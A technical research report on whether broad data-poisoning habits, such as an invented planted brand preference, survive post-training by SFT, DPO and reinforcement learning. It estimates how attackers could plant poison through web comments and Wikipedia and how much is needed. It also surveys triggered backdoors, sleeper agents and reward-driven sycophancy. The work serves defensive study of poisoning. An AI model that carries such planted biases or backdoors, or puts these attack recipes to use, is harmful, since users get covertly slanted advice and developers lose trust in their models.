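# Why broad behavioral poisons can survive later training that never penalizes them

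## Broad poisons, later training and the difference between exposure and opposition

Data poisoning means planting material in a language model's training data to change how the finished model behaves. Most research on it concerns dramatic behavior that a secret phrase triggers, such as writing gibberish or helping with a crime. A milder kind of poison gives the model a habit that appears in ordinary conversation, such as recommending one brand too often, speaking warmly of one political party or overusing a turn of phrase. After a model first learns from raw text, developers keep training it for reasons unrelated to any such habit. Whether that later training removes the habit anyway is an open question with practical consequences.

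A clean model asked a hundred times to suggest a printer for a home office might name a company called Orvane five times. (The company and the figures are invented.) Someone at Orvane then plants favorable material on the web, and a model that learns from it names Orvane twenty times. The advice stays fluent and, because Orvane makes decent printers, mostly sound. Only a count over many answers would show the difference.

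Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested a close precedent for this example in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, where they planted preferences between rival products. Their illustration is a model that always rates HP printers above Epson ones. They wrote short dialogues in which a user asks which of two products is better and the assistant always favors the same one, then mixed them into the training text for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

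### How a poison enters the data

The public web is the broadest route for getting poisoned text into training data. Zhang and colleagues multiplied an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of one open training dataset. They concluded that an attacker could control up to 0.27% of the data through Wikipedia alone, while their experiments needed 0.1%. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied comment sections in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* and found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In simulation, about 72% of planted comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these three percentages gives a chance of about 0.13% that a comment planted on a random page ends up in the training data.

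Commenting is cheap to automate, so an attacker can make up for the low chance per page by trying many pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, needed only 250 poisoned documents to make models produce gibberish after a secret phrase, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. At a 0.13% chance per page, planting 250 documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Instilling a brand preference may well take more poisoned text. The smallest dose that Graf and colleagues tested on their largest model works out at about half a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or something like ten thousand planted comments of typical length in the final data.

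Poison can also enter later in training, through the smaller datasets that developers buy or commission. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply example conversations, but that nobody has closely studied how practical this route is. A slant can also enter through judgments about which of two responses is better. In one experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a tenth of the training pairs contained a response with a negative stance on AI, marked as better, and a response without that stance. The models learned to prefer the slanted response in nearly all of those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to what they wrote on new prompts.

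### Triggers and broad poisons

A trigger is a phrase or feature in the prompt that activates a planted behavior, which otherwise stays hidden. In *ToxScreen* (2026), some test models have a single-word trigger, some react to any of several expressions for Joe Biden, and some react to prompts in the style of Gen-Z slang. Triggers are useful to an attacker because a developer who tests the model without the trigger sees normal behavior.

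A broad poison is training data planted to give a model a habit that appears on ordinary prompts, without a secret trigger phrase. Zhang and colleagues made the same distinction among their four attacks. Three depended on a trigger string, but the fourth, which instilled product preferences, needed none and could affect anyone who asked about the products.

The line between broad poisons and backdoors with triggers is not sharp. The Orvane habit also depends on a feature of the prompt, since it appears when people ask about printers but not when they ask about soup. It is broad because ordinary users meet that condition without meaning to, whereas hardly anyone types a random string by accident. Some cases fall in between, such as the poison in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, whose "trigger" is the topic of AI. For predicting what later training will do to any of these habits,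 the relevant fact is how often the habit's condition appears in the prompts used in that training.

### The stages of training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a current training recipe unusually fully, because the team released the data and intermediate versions along with the final models. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then briefly on long documents. The result is a base model, which only continues text rather than answering questions (*What Broke & Why*, 2026).

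All training after that is post-training, which has three parts in Olmo 3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference training then uses judgments of which of two responses is better. Olmo 3 does this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

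The score in reinforcement learning can come from a verifiable reward or a reward model. A verifiable reward is an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a sum is correct. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as a fixed rule that replaces a learned judge. A reward model is a learned judge, which developers train on preference judgments so that it can score any response. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, uses a reward model for open-ended requests, where no automatic check exists. A request for printer advice has no automatic check either. The reinforcement learning prompts in Olmo 3 also go beyond problems with checkable answers.

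The training stages differ in who writes the responses, which affects how directly they act on a habit. In reinforcement learning, the poisoned model itself writes "I'd go for the Orvane" and receives a score for it. In SFT, someone else has written the answer, and the model's own inclination matters only as a starting point. DPO usually uses a fixed set of response pairs, some of which may come from quite different models.

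### Why one might expect a visible habit to disappear

The Orvane poison may seem less worrying than one triggered by a secret phrase. Later training can leave the secret phrase's effect intact because the phrase never comes up there. The Orvane habit is visible in ordinary answers about printers, and raters and reward models will score thousands of those, so a reader might expect training to remove the excess eventually.

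Related work has made similar claims. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) concerns a far graver poison, a model's secret loyalty to some person or group. It suggests that auditors today could probably catch a loyalty that operates all the time by behavioral testing alone, and calls loyalties that need a password "very hard for audits to catch". This claim is about detection, and a developer who detects a habit still has to do something about it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) addresses training more directly. In its experiments on models that misbehave after training on bad examples, common remedies suppressed the misbehavior that appeared everywhere, but some misbehavior tied to particular contexts remained. It also cites the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), models whose triggered behavior outlasted SFT, reinforcement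 learning and training on adversarial prompts.

Later training reduces a habit when responses without it score better than responses with it, so exposing the habit to raters is not enough to remove it. Suppose a rater compares two answers to a printer question. One recommends Orvane and has a tidy list of running costs, while the other recommends a rival and rambles. The rater picks the first. The rater saw the habit of recommending Orvane, but the choice did nothing to discourage it and, if anything, reinforced it. If responses with and without the habit score the same on average, there is no particular reason to expect it to shrink, however many people see it.

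The closest published argument to this reply concerns a triggered poison. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes giving a poisoned agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) further training on 200 clean retail tasks, with a reward only for completing the task. The paper concludes that such a reward does not penalize the planted behavior as long as the agent can misbehave and still finish the job. But the 200 tasks also left out the trigger, so the behavior could have escaped correction either because the reward did not penalize it or because nothing triggered it. Separating these explanations requires a habit that is visible throughout training and a reward that is the same with or without it.

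### Exposure, opposition and indifference

Exposure means that the planted behavior appears, or would appear, on the prompts used in a later training stage. Opposition means that the stage's data or reward makes the behavior less likely by favoring responses that lack it. Indifference means that responses with and without the behavior score equally, on average. A stage can also favor the behavior. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies this in a model whose biased responses also tend to be its better ones, so a judge who rewards quality also strengthens the bias.

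Whether a habit is exposed depends on both the habit and the prompts used in a training stage, so a broad habit may not be exposed. An overused turn of phrase would appear in responses to almost any prompt. The Orvane habit would appear only when the later prompts ask about printers, which may be rare. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, searched 260,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs for requests for advice in 26 product categories. The brand that most models tend to recommend came up first in three of the chosen answers and one of the rejected ones.

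Such data may still affect a model's brand preferences. In the same study, preference training raised the probability of the commonly recommended brand over the market leader by 24 points in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and by 11 and 16 points in two related models. Parikh suspects that the student model picks up something like the brand preferences of the models used as judges, even from comparisons about other matters. There is partial evidence for this, as one of the three models moved 8 points toward the brands its judge would recommend. A dataset that never mentions Orvane could therefore still change how the model treats it, so the effect has to be measured in the trained model.

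Later training can also oppose a behavior that never appears during that training. If raters dislike sales talk in general, a model may learn to avoid it even when a prompt contains a secret phrase that no rater ever typed. Exposure and opposition can therefore vary separately, which gives four cases. In the lower row, the poison makes the model promote Orvane only when a prompt contains the words "blue heron".

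| | The stage opposes the habit | The stage does not oppose the habit |
|---|---|---|
| **The later prompts expose the habit** | Raters see answers to printer questions and mark down those that push Orvane. | Raters see answers to printer questions and judge only clarity; Orvane answers win as often as others. |
| **The later prompts do not expose the habit** | No prompt contains "blue heron", but raters mark down brand promotion wherever they meet it. | No prompt contains "blue heron", and the model trains only on sums with an automatic check. |

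Some existing experiments fit these cells more easily than others. The experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) clearly fits the lower left cell. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues planted a phrase that made models comply with harmful requests more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training against harmful answers brought that rate close to zero, even though the phrase did not occur in the training data. They describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than gone, because a little poison in the preference data brought it back.

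*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) belongs in the lower right. In that paper, a triggered behavior lasted through a full clean post-training pipeline even when the poison made up 0.0005% of the data. The paper's explanation is that clean post-training can teach a model to follow instructions without correcting a false belief from pre-training. Poison that stated the belief worked much better than poison that demonstrated the behavior in sample dialogues, perhaps because clean conversations about the same situations overwrite the demonstrations. That would count as opposition by example, even though no one aimed the training at the poison.

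The upper right cell is in dispute. The product preferences in Zhang and colleagues' study seem to belong there, since they outlasted clean SFT and DPO that did not target them. The triggered compliance with harmful requests in the same study did not measurably persist, so the open behavior outlasted the hidden one, contrary to the expectation. This is suggestive, but the later data were general chat and safety conversations, which may contain few questions comparing products. If so, the preferences were broad but rarely exposed, and their survival is weak evidence about what happens to a habit that raters do see.

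### The hypothesis

The argument about Orvane depends on a hypothesis about the average direction of the training signal. With exposure held fixed, a broad poison should shrink under later training that opposes it and largely survive training that neither opposes nor favors it. This could be wrong. If a visible habit faded just as fast when responses with and without it scored the same as when raters marked it down, opposition would not be needed to remove it, and the relaxed view of visible poisons would be right, though for a different reason.

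Some evidence already counts against a strong version of this claim. Graf and colleagues found that ordinary SFT on clean chat and safety examples greatly weakened planted brand preferences, most of all in their larger models, although they had not designed those examples to counter the preferences. Souly and colleagues saw a triggered behavior slowly decay when they continued pre-training on clean text. Training can evidently weaken a behavior it was not aimed at, which this report calls incidental forgetting. Clean examples may also oppose a habit unintentionally, for instance by showing balanced answers where the poisoned model would have taken a side. In the case of Orvane, incidental forgetting should weaken the habit whatever recommendations the later examples contain, whereas the effect of opposition by example should depend on how often those examples name Orvane.

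## What each kind of training does to a habit it does not score

Part of the hypothesis follows from the mathematics of training, without any experiment. When reinforcement learning with a reward model runs to its optimum, a short formula gives the share of responses that show a habit, and that share stays the same if the habit doesn't affect the reward. Much the same is true of DPO and of best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. SFT differs because it pulls the model toward whatever the examples contain. The Orvane poison can serve as the test case for all four methods. The poisoned model names Orvane in 20% of its answers to a printer question, compared with 5% for a clean model.

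### Reward training with a KL penalty

Training on reward alone can push a model into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before the stage. For each prompt x, training looks for the model π that maximizes

E_π[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward r of the model's responses y. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far π has moved from the reference model π_ref. It is the average, over π's responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

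*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a compact proof of the solution. Take the derivative with respect to the probability of each response, require the probabilities to sum to 1, and the optimum is

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every response keeps its old probability, times a factor that depends only on its reward. A habit can therefore gain or lose ground only through the rewards of the responses that carry it.

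To find the new share of a habit f, add up the responses that have it. If the reference model shows the habit with probability p, those responses now total p · E_ref[exp(r/β) | f] / Z, and the others total (1−p) · E_ref[exp(r/β) | not f] / Z. Dividing one by the other removes Z:

new odds of f = old odds of f × E_ref[exp(r/β) | f] / E_ref[exp(r/β) | not f]

A share of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives an equivalent result for a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. It gives the result as a change in the share p, which is proportional to p(1−p), so training changes the share very little when a habit is almost always absent or almost always present.

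In the simplest case, the habit adds a fixed amount Δ to a response's reward, and rewards are otherwise distributed identically in the two groups of responses. The ratio in the formula is then exp(Δ/β), so the log-odds of the habit shift by Δ/β. With β = 0.1, the 20% habit changes as follows.

| Reward gap Δ | Factor on the odds | Share after the stage | Chance that a rater prefers the response with the habit, other things equal |
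|---|---|---|---|
| −0.32 | 0.04 | 1% | 42% |
| −0.16 | 0.20 | 5% | 46% |
| −0.10 | 0.37 | 8% | 47.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| +0.10 | 2.7 | 40% | 52.5% |
| +0.32 | 25 | 86% | 58% |

The last column comes from the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of fitting a reward model, in which a score difference of d means that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response with probability 1/(1+e^−d). Even a slight preference is enough to change the habit. If raters picked the Orvane answer 46% of the time, training to the optimum would bring the habit back to the clean model's rate of 5%.

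GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) proved in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two responses with equal rewards, as in the row with no gap, keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model, however strong the penalty is. The result also holds for forward KL, which measures the divergence in the opposite direction, although the rest of the formula changes. Training could make the printer advice far clearer and more accurate, and a fifth of the improved answers would still name Orvane.

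### Weak penalties and successive stages

When β is small, even a tiny reward gap can greatly change how common a habit is at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value, and at that setting a reward difference of 0.1 between two initially equal responses makes the better one 2.6 × 10^43 times as likely. For the Orvane habit, a gap of −0.0032 would be enough to cut it to 1%, which corresponds to raters preferring the answer without Orvane 50.08% of the time. No real group of raters is indifferent to that precision, so with a weak penalty and unlimited training nearly every habit would end up either dominant or rare. In practice, whether a stage with nearly indifferent raters leaves a habit alone depends on how close training gets to that optimum.

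Each post-training stage usually measures its penalty from the model that the previous one produced. Sanderson and colleagues set up their pipeline of SFT, DPO and reward training this way, with the DPO model as the reference for the last stage. When successive reward-based stages reach their optimum, their shifts add up:

final log-odds = initial log-odds + Δ₁/β₁ + Δ₂/β₂ + …

Ten indifferent stages add ten zeros, which leaves Orvane at 20%. In this model, more training is no remedy in itself. Ten stages with a gap of −0.01 each and β = 0.1 would bring the habit down to 8%, as much as one stage with a gap of −0.1, and a later stage with a gap of +0.1 would restore it. (If a developer measured every penalty from the original poisoned model instead, only the last stage's reward would count at the optimum.)

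### The direct and bundled parts of the reward gap

A scorer may dislike brand recommendations as such. This is the direct part of the reward gap. The bundled part comes from other differences between the responses, such as accuracy or layout, that happen to go along with the habit. It expresses the bias-quality correlation in units of reward. If q(y) is the reward a response earns for everything else and d is the reward for the habit itself, then r(y) = q(y) + d when the habit is present, r(y) = q(y) when it is absent, and the average gap is

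Δ = d + b, where b = E_ref[q | f] − E_ref[q | not f]

If raters slightly dislike promotion (d = −0.05) but the poisoned model gives its Orvane answers a better structure (b = +0.15), the gap is +0.10 and the habit doubles to 40% despite the raters' dislike. If raters have no view of Orvane but the planted text was clumsy, so that answers modeled on it are worse by 0.10, the habit falls to 8%. Training can therefore change the habit even when raters are indifferent to the brand.

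*Alignment Tampering* measured both parts in a model that overuses the word "AI". When two responses had similar content but only one used the word, the judge (GPT-4.1) chose the one without it in 79.4% of cases, so the direct part was strongly negative. But among the model's own responses, those with the word ranked better on average (1.73 out of four, compared with 2.59 for those without it), and training strengthened the habit. Four outside reward models also scored matched text higher without the word but the model's own responses higher with it. When the researchers trained a version whose responses were about equally good with and without the word, selection by reward no longer increased its use.

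The researchers created this correlation on purpose, by pairing the word with accurate, safe answers and its absence with harmful ones. The experiment shows that a bundled part can outweigh a direct part of the opposite sign, but not how often an ordinary poison comes with such a correlation. A natural test for bias in a reward model is to add or remove the habit in otherwise identical text. That test is incomplete because it measures only d, while training responds to d and b together.

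Comparing average rewards can also mislead, because the formula compares averages of exp(r/β), which give high rewards more weight. If every rival answer scores 0, while half of the Orvane answers score +0.1 and half score −0.1, the two groups have the same average reward. At β = 0.1 the habit still rises to 28%, because the good Orvane answers gain more probability than the bad ones lose. Equal average rewards therefore leave the habit only approximately unchanged, and the approximation works best when training pressure is light or the two groups have similar spreads of reward.

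A habit that grows under light training pressure can shrink under heavier pressure. Suppose all Orvane answers score 0.1, while nine in ten rival answers score 0 and the tenth scores 0.2. The Orvane answers lead by 0.08 on average. At β = 0.1 the habit grows to 29%, but under the heavier pressure of β = 0.02 it drops below 2%, because training has shifted most of the probability onto the few rival answers that score 0.2. Shapira and colleagues note the opposite reversal, where a handful of very high-scoring responses with the bad habit dominate under strong pressure. A bundled advantage is therefore most durable when the model has no good responses without the habit.

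The gap also varies by prompt. If half the printer prompts have a gap of +0.1 and half −0.1, the share ends at 40% on one half and 8% on the other, which averages to 24%. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the average reward favored agreeing with the user's mistake on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Selection by reward increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

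The same paper also gives the smallest correction that stops a habit from growing, which is to subtract β times the logarithm of the ratio in the odds formula from the reward of each response that has the habit. If the gap is constant, this amount is Δ. The correction only keeps the habit's rate from changing during the stage. Bringing Orvane from 20% back down to 5% would require subtracting a further 0.16.

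### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward to choose among N answers without changing the model that writes them. Suppose each answer names Orvane with probability p = 20%. If the score is unrelated to Orvane, the chosen answer also names it 20% of the time, whatever N is. If answers naming Orvane always score higher, the chosen answer lacks Orvane only when all N do, so the share naming it is 1−(1−p)^N, or 36% for two draws, 59% for four, 83% for eight and 97% for sixteen. If answers naming a rival always score higher, the share is p^N, or 4% for two draws and 0.2% for four.

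Only the order of the scores matters here, so a consistent lead of 0.001 has the same effect as a lead of 10. Under a KL penalty, the shift grows with the size of the gap. Most real cases lie between the extremes because the scores of the two groups overlap. With two draws, if an Orvane answer outscores a rival answer with probability w, the share becomes p² + 2p(1−p)w. At w = 60%, a 20% share becomes 23%. More draws put more weight on the top of the range, so the result at N = 16 depends on which group supplies the very best responses. In *Alignment Tampering*, the word habit went from 20% at N = 1 to 60% at N = 16, well above the indifferent case and well below the ceiling of 97%.

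A developer who uses best-of-N only to choose which answer to show doesn't change the habit in the model. Fine-tuning the model on the chosen answers trains it to show the habit as often as those answers do.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO aims at the same optimum as KL-penalized reward training. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same prompt, it minimizes

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ] )

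where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, starting from the reference model.

The probability of a particular Orvane answer is the probability that the model names Orvane times the probability of that answer given that it does. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. When the chosen and rejected responses both name Orvane, subtracting one log probability from the other removes the term for naming Orvane, in both the new model and the reference model. Training on the pair therefore teaches the model which Orvane answer is better and has no effect on how often it names Orvane. The same cancellation occurs when neither response names it.

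Only mixed pairs affect the habit. If the Orvane answer is the chosen one in a share w of them, and other differences balance out, the loss is lowest when the log-odds of the habit have shifted by (1/β) · ln(w/(1−w)). An even split gives no shift. With β = 0.1 and a starting rate of 20%, a share of 52.5% takes the habit to 40%, a share of 47.5% takes it to 8%, and a share of 60% takes it to 94%. The first two results match the table because ln(w/(1−w)) takes the place of the reward gap.

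The formula does not include the number of mixed pairs, but that number greatly affects how reliable the push is. If raters are indifferent and the dataset has four mixed pairs, chance alone produces a three-to-one split half of the time. Training can then push a rare habit in either direction even though the raters have no preference. With a thousand mixed pairs, the split would be close to even.

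The cancellation assumes that the model can adjust the habit separately from everything else in a response. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) reach a different result for when good responses compete with bad ones. In their analysis, DPO gives a bigger push to the less likely of two equally good responses, which draws their probabilities together. With one good Orvane answer at 20% and one good rival answer at 80%, this would move the Orvane answer up toward 50%, although it was not preferred to the rival in any pair. The prediction is about individual responses, so the size of the effect is hard to judge for a habit spread over thousands of answers.

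### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT has no reward, and its loss, −log π(y|x) averaged over the examples, is lowest when the model produces each kind of response as often as the examples do. Consider what this does to the log-odds of naming Orvane on a printer prompt. An example that names Orvane pushes them up in proportion to 1−p, and an example that does not pushes them down in proportion to p. If a share q of the examples name Orvane, the average push is proportional to

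q − p

Training on examples leaves the habit unchanged only when the examples show it exactly as often as the model does. If the model names Orvane 20% of the time, clean examples that name it 5% of the time pull the model toward 5%. Examples that recommend no brand pull the rate toward zero for Orvane and every other brand. Ordinary examples therefore weaken the habit by default, so the lack of a penalty protects it in preference training but not in training on examples.

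The pull weakens as the habit becomes rare, because another answer without Orvane changes a model very little if it already names Orvane only 1% of the time. If the examples never name Orvane and the step size stays fixed, getting from 20% to 1% takes about six times as much training as getting from 20% to 5%. Some of the habit is therefore likely to remain even after SFT on exactly the right prompts.

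This result depends on where the examples come from. Some developers fine-tune a model on its own highest-scoring responses. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this as approximating reward training, with the filtered responses standing in for the target distribution. If naming Orvane doesn't affect whether a response passes the filter, a fifth of the surviving examples will name it. Then q equals p, and SFT should reduce the habit no more than reward training would.

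Most examples in an SFT dataset have nothing to do with printers. An example about soup contains no information about how often to name Orvane, and if a model stored its behavior on each prompt separately, training on that example would not change the habit. But real models use the same weights for both prompts, so learning about soup can change the printer answers. This incidental forgetting causes some of the decline measured in experiments after clean SFT. The size and direction of the change cannot be predicted from the loss function.

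### Where the formulas fail

The formula for reward training describes the end point, π⋆, but real training stops before reaching it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence between the current model and π⋆, so an unfinished run leaves the model only part of the way there. The sign of a predicted shift is therefore more reliable than its size. A gap of −0.32 may leave much more than 1% of the habit, and a slight positive gap may do less harm than the table suggests.

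The KL penalty also protects a minority habit only weakly. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that the standard penalty discourages the model from producing responses that the reference model rarely gives, but does little to stop it from dropping responses that the reference model would have given. If a habit appears in 20% of responses, dropping it entirely, with everything else unchanged, adds a penalty of −ln(0.8), or 0.22, times β. That is 0.022 units of reward at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001 it is 0.00022, which an accuracy gain of about 0.02 percentage points would offset.

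An ideal optimizer would improve accuracy and keep the habit, but a real network may not be able to do both. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot represent the ideal target, a small β makes any advantage in reward outweigh closeness to the original model. Training can then remove or exaggerate a habit as a side effect of improving something else.

Some recipes drop the penalty altogether. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, set β to 0 throughout their study of training with verifiable rewards. Once every answer is correct, they prove, any mixture of correct answers is equally good by the objective, so the mixture depends on how training happened to get there. They analyze group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several answers to a prompt and scores each against the group's average.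 A frequent correct answer turns up more often in the group and receives more upward pushes, so its lead over a rarer correct answer tends to widen. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar rule for plain reward maximization, where the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

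Here p is the probability of an outcome and a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. When two outcomes have equal positive advantages, the more probable one becomes even more probable relative to the other.

A reward that doesn't depend on brand could shrink or strengthen the Orvane habit, depending on which answers the network treats as one kind. If all the other answers count as one kind, with 80% to Orvane's 20%, the habit would shrink, which contradicts the simple prediction. If they count as eight brands with 10% each, Orvane is the most common answer and its share would grow. The theory doesn't specify which grouping applies. Either effect also requires some answers in the group to score worse than others, because equal scores make all the advantages zero.

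Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar disagree, concluding that GRPO preserves the ratio between equally good answers, apart from noise. The conclusions differ because they rest on different assumptions about the updates. Sinha and colleagues assume ordinary gradient steps on the scores from which a model computes its probabilities, and those steps are larger for likelier outcomes. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume that equal rewards produce equal proportional growth. A large network follows neither assumption exactly. Lochab and colleagues did observe the widening lead in a small simulation with three correct outputs, which confirms their derivation, but the simulation was far simpler than a chat model. The disagreement matters less with a KL penalty, which pulls the mixture back. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that in a related model even a tiny penalty replaces complete collapse with a stable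 mixture, although that mixture can be very close to collapse.

The habit's frequency can also drift at random, because each update uses a limited sample of responses. Among a thousand responses to printer questions, the share that names Orvane will typically differ from 20% by a little over one percentage point. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe how these errors accumulate with the equations that population genetics uses for neutral genes. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) finds the same process when simple text models learn repeatedly from their own output. The expected share of a phrase stays constant, but a rare phrase can disappear for good when a sample happens to omit it. If such a process ran long enough, a neutral 20% habit would vanish in 80% of runs and take over completely in the other 20%. A habit's disappearance in a single training run is therefore weak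 evidence that anything opposed it.

Reinforcement learning that deliberately penalizes a habit also has less effect when the habit is rare, because a reward acts only on responses the model produces. With eight samples per prompt, a habit present in 20% of responses appears at least once in 83% of groups, but a habit present in 1% appears in only 8%. The remaining Orvane answers would therefore seldom be penalized.

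Finally, the formulas treat each prompt separately, but training on one prompt changes the answers to others, as it did in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues and by Parikh. So Orvane may not stay at 20% even if the gap on printer questions is zero.

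## What clean example responses remove, and what they leave

Two research groups have measured how much clean SFT weakens a habit that its examples rarely touch, using brand preferences planted in the pre-training data of small language models. One group reported that the preferences persisted, and the other reported that they mostly faded.

### Preferences that outlasted SFT and DPO

Zhang and colleagues ran the first such test. They trained five models, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of that text, or 100 million tokens. The preference attack covered 50 pairs of rival products, with the favored product picked at random, and 50 pairs of factual claims, with the false one always favored (for example, that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest). GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each pair. The researchers put 40 into the training text with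 the favored answer and kept 10 for testing.

The SFT data came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harm. DPO then used the same two sources. The test compared the probabilities of two opposite answers, such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and the same sentence with the names switched. After both stages, the poisoned models favored the planted answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Bar charts in the paper show the increases on a scale that runs to 25 percentage points. The paper also prints a free-form answer from the 7-billion-parameter model, which incorrectly states that Texas is not larger than California and gives Texas less than half its true area.

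In this paper, an attack is persistent if it has a measurable effect at the end of post-training compared with an unpoisoned model. That is a low bar, because a preference that had lost nine tenths of its strength would still count if the last tenth was measurable. The researchers did not score the preferences before post-training, and give only sample responses from that point, including one that recommends HP over Epson for high-volume printing. The experiment therefore shows that some of the preference survived, but not how much.

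### The jailbreak that did not persist

Among the study's three triggered attacks, the one that produced gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts after SFT and DPO, and it remained effective when only 0.001% of the pre-training tokens were poisoned. Clean post-training evidently does not remove every poisoned behavior. But this attack was hidden during the later stages, so it provides little evidence about whether a behavior visible during those stages would survive.

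The jailbreak attack, which aimed to make models comply with harmful requests, left no measurable increase in unsafe answers, while the brand preferences persisted. This may be because safety training opposed harmful compliance but nothing opposed the brand preferences. In the first version of the paper, from October 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote that safety fine-tuning "overwrites the backdoor", but they allowed that their models might have been too weak to learn the behavior in the first place.

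In the version published at ICLR in 2025, Zhang and colleagues drop the first explanation. They state that SFT and DPO did not cause the failure, because the poisoned models could not reliably produce the behavior even before safety training. When they gave the 7-billion-parameter base model a request about smuggling cocaine, along with the trigger, it wrote a rambling and useless reply. Post-training had very little to remove, so the jailbreak's absence at the end is not evidence that training against a habit removes it. The study also does not show that open habits outlast hidden ones, since the hidden habit that failed had never properly formed and the other two triggered attacks persisted.

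### How much clean SFT removed

Graf and colleagues measured planted preferences before and after SFT, so we can calculate retention, the share of a poison's measured effect that remains after a later stage. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned model's training data included text favoring one company over a rival: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. This text consisted of 40 handwritten questions with answers, repeated until they made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens.

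The researchers then trained the models on the safety and chat parts of Olmo 3's SFT data twice. They scored each model on 20 new questions per company pair, comparing the probability of an answer favoring the promoted company with that of the same answer with the two names swapped. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%, where 50% means no preference. The table shows how many percentage points higher the models given the highest dose of poison scored than clean models of the same size. The dialogue poison labeled its speakers as user and assistant, and the unlabeled poison was plain text.

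| Parameters | Dialogue poison, before SFT | After SFT | Retention | Unlabeled poison, before SFT | After SFT | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% | +17.7 | +9.0 | 51% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% | +19.4 | +7.7 | 40% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% | +19.6 | +2.0 | 10% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% | +17.4 | +0.1 | 1% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% | +18.2 | −0.3 | none |

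Untargeted SFT removed about six sevenths of the dialogue poison's effect in the largest model and all of the unlabeled poison's effect. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a broad poison easily survives later training. If the Orvane habit weakened in the same proportion as the dialogue poison, a 15-point excess over the clean model would shrink to about two points, and the model would name Orvane in 7% of its answers instead of 20%.

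In the largest model, an attacker who planted a hundred times as many comments would have gained only 0.3 points after SFT. The lowest dose of dialogue poison raised the score by 11.2 points before SFT and 2.3 points after it, while a dose a hundred times larger raised it by 19.0 and 2.6 points.

Small differences in these results deserve little weight. Each figure rests on 60 test questions, 20 for each pair of companies, and the paper gives no error bars. The 709-million-parameter model kept less of the dialogue poison than the larger one, but that difference may well be chance. The paper also compares every poisoned model of a given size with the same clean model, so an unusually low score for the clean model would make all the remaining effects look bigger. It is hard to tell whether the remaining 2.6 points are a real effect. The drop is much clearer, since the dialogue poison's effect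 shrank in all 15 combinations of size and dose.

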